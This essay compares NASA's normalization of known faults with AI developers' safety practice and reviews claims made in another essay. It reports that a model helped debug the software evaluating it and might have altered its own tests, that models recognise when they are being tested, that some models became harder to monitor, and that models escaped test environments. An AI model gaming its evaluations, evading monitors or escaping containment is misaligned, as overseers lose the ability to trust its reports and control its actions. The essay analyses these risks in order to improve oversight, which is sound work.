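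### Do AI companies repeat Challenger's pattern?

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay also titled *Moonshot Safety*, argues that AI developers are failing in the same way. Its main example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. According to the card, staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. A model could have misused that access to make itself look safer or weaker than it was. Anthropic described this as a risk it was "actively monitoring".

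The essay compares this to the handling of the O-rings. In its view, the company knew about a problem, wrote it down and carried on, under pressure from competitors instead of a launch schedule, and each release that causes no disaster makes the next one seem safer.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Shuttle engineers could measure how much rubber each flight had burned away, but nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 altered its tests. The weakness is closer to a common-cause failure, because one flaw in the model could affect both its behaviour and the software meant to detect that flaw. The essay sensibly proposes that if a model has worked on its own tests, a separate team should check the result with a different model or with no AI at all. It also asserts that nobody at Anthropic made an independent check, which may be true, but a company can make checks that it does not publish.

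The essay's second charge, that Anthropic broke a promise, is partly right. The company's 2023 policy committed it to defining AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had named some abilities that would require Level 4, such as giving substantial help to a state's weapons programme, but it had not worked out most of the Level 4 protections.

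The essay objects that Level 4 was still undefined in April 2026, but by then Anthropic had rewritten its policy and largely abandoned the levels, which is more serious. NASA waived its launch constraint and kept flying, while Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with a policy that allows it to report a risk and continue. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it wrote the original levels for systems that nobody had yet built. NASA changes its requirements too, but a NASA programme needs approval from people outside the programme to waive a major requirement, whereas Anthropic needed only its own approval.

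### What Apollo and the Soviets actually did

The essay is less reliable on history. Apollo 8 contradicts its claim that Apollo skipped no step. NASA also dropped a planned test of the lander in high Earth orbit, and years earlier had decided to fly all three stages of the Saturn V together on the rocket's first launch instead of adding them one flight at a time.

After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months and redesigned the capsule, as the essay says. The programme continued with three uncrewed missions in that time. The Soviets also paused crewed flights, although the essay says they did not. After Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1 that April, they flew no cosmonauts for 18 months and tested the capsule without crews.

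The Soviet Moon rocket supports the essay better. Engineers never fired its complete first stage on the ground, and all four of its launches failed. This is good evidence for testing, but it doesn't show that a company that pauses will beat its rivals. NASA had far more money than the Soviet program, and an AI company may not have that advantage over its competitors.

### Faults that developers have come to expect

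Models' ability to recognise tests is a stronger candidate for normalization. It weakened Anthropic's evidence on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The companies and tests differed, so these cases do not establish a trend. But the problem affects the evidence that gates depend on, it recurs from model to model, and nobody has a reliable fix.

Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, but OpenAI released it partly because it broke fewer rules overall. That trade was defensible for one release. But if each model is slightly harder to monitor than the last, and developers approve each one because the difference is small, monitoring could stop working without any single release looking reckless. NASA's managers judged erosion in much the same way, by comparing it with the erosion they had already accepted.

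A company can also drift by measuring a problem too favourably. METR found that Anthropic had done this in its August risk report, which understated how much AI was accelerating research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

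An important difference from NASA is that Anthropic had invited in the people who found the error, and they published their finding within three months of the report. NASA had a right to Boeing's simulator data but never looked at it.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Like Thiokol's engineers, Robinson was well placed to know how his company handled bad news. But outsiders can't tell from one resignation which fault OpenAI was tolerating, and people leave companies for many reasons. Starliner's investigators could compare 66 accounts, and nobody has published anything similar about an AI company.

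### Companies that stopped

The best evidence against the essay is that AI companies have recently stopped work because of safety problems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model. The company had decided that, without better protections, criminals would be more likely to misuse the model and the model would be more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company is also limiting its own staff's use of the model. These limits matter because delaying only the public release would have left internal use unrestricted.

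Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. He said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones.

Anthropic found that a protection fell short and held back a product it could have sold, which is not how NASA behaved with the O-rings. OpenAI's reply to Robinson also has some support, because the company halted some training in both August and September.

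These pauses came after a summer in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped their test environments. NASA also acted firmly after its accidents. Normalization sets in later, when a fault has recurred a few times without serious harm and the people who insisted on stopping start to look timid. We can't tell from a few pauses within four months whether AI companies will still stop for the tenth incident.

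Competition could weaken their resolve. Amodei presents the delay as an example that should encourage other companies to act responsibly, and he wants legislation to let a federal body decide when training should pause. If rivals ignore the example, Anthropic will face an argument like the one that misled NASA about Starliner. NASA thought it would be safer with a second capsule, and Anthropic's staff may think the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. Even if these beliefs are true, they can lead people to excuse a fault.

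### When is it reasonable to go on with a known fault?

No rocket or AI model is free of faults, so a rule against releasing anything with a known fault would block every launch and every model release. Artemis II shows how people can accept a known fault more carefully. It flew with the kind of heat shield that had lost chunks on the previous flight, but engineers had first found out why the material broke off and reproduced the effect on the ground. NASA then changed the re-entry path, and an independent team reviewed the work. Some experts still objected, including the former astronaut Charles Camarda, and the crew's safe return does not prove them wrong. The decision is more defensible than the one to launch Challenger because of the work NASA did before the flight.

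The food wholesaler faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent sometimes pays a £60 invoice twice, and the supplier always refunds the money. After six months, the clerks no longer mention it. Then the agent pays a £900 invoice twice, and the wholesaler gets that money back too. Everyone is used to duplicate payments by the time the agent pays £40,000 twice to a supplier that has just gone bankrupt.

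The owner could instead have found the cause the first time. The agent might have been treating reminders as new invoices, a fault that would affect large payments as much as small ones. If the fix had to wait, the owner could have set a limit in writing, such as two duplicates a month and none above £100, and agreed that the agent would stop making payments if it went over. The £900 duplicate would then have stopped it. Anyone who wanted to switch the agent back on would have had to show that the problem was under control, instead of the clerks having to prove that the agent was dangerous.

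The limit has to be set before the result is known. If the owner had waited until after the £900 payment, £1,000 would have seemed reasonable. It also helps if someone else has to agree to any change, because the person who wants to raise the limit has usually just gone over it.

AI developers often can't meet the first of these conditions, because nobody fully understands why a model recognises a test, and engineers can't take a model apart as they would a valve. The other two conditions therefore matter more. OpenAI could publish a minimum score for how easily a monitor can follow a model, and apply it to every later release. The right number would be hard to choose, but even a rough one would stop the company from judging each model only against the last.

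Anthropic's delay puts the burden of proof in the right place, since the company won't release the model until it is satisfied with its progress. But Amodei has not said what result would satisfy the company. Before it tests its classifiers again, Anthropic could publish the standard they must meet. Outsiders could then tell in January whether the protections had improved or the company had run out of patience.
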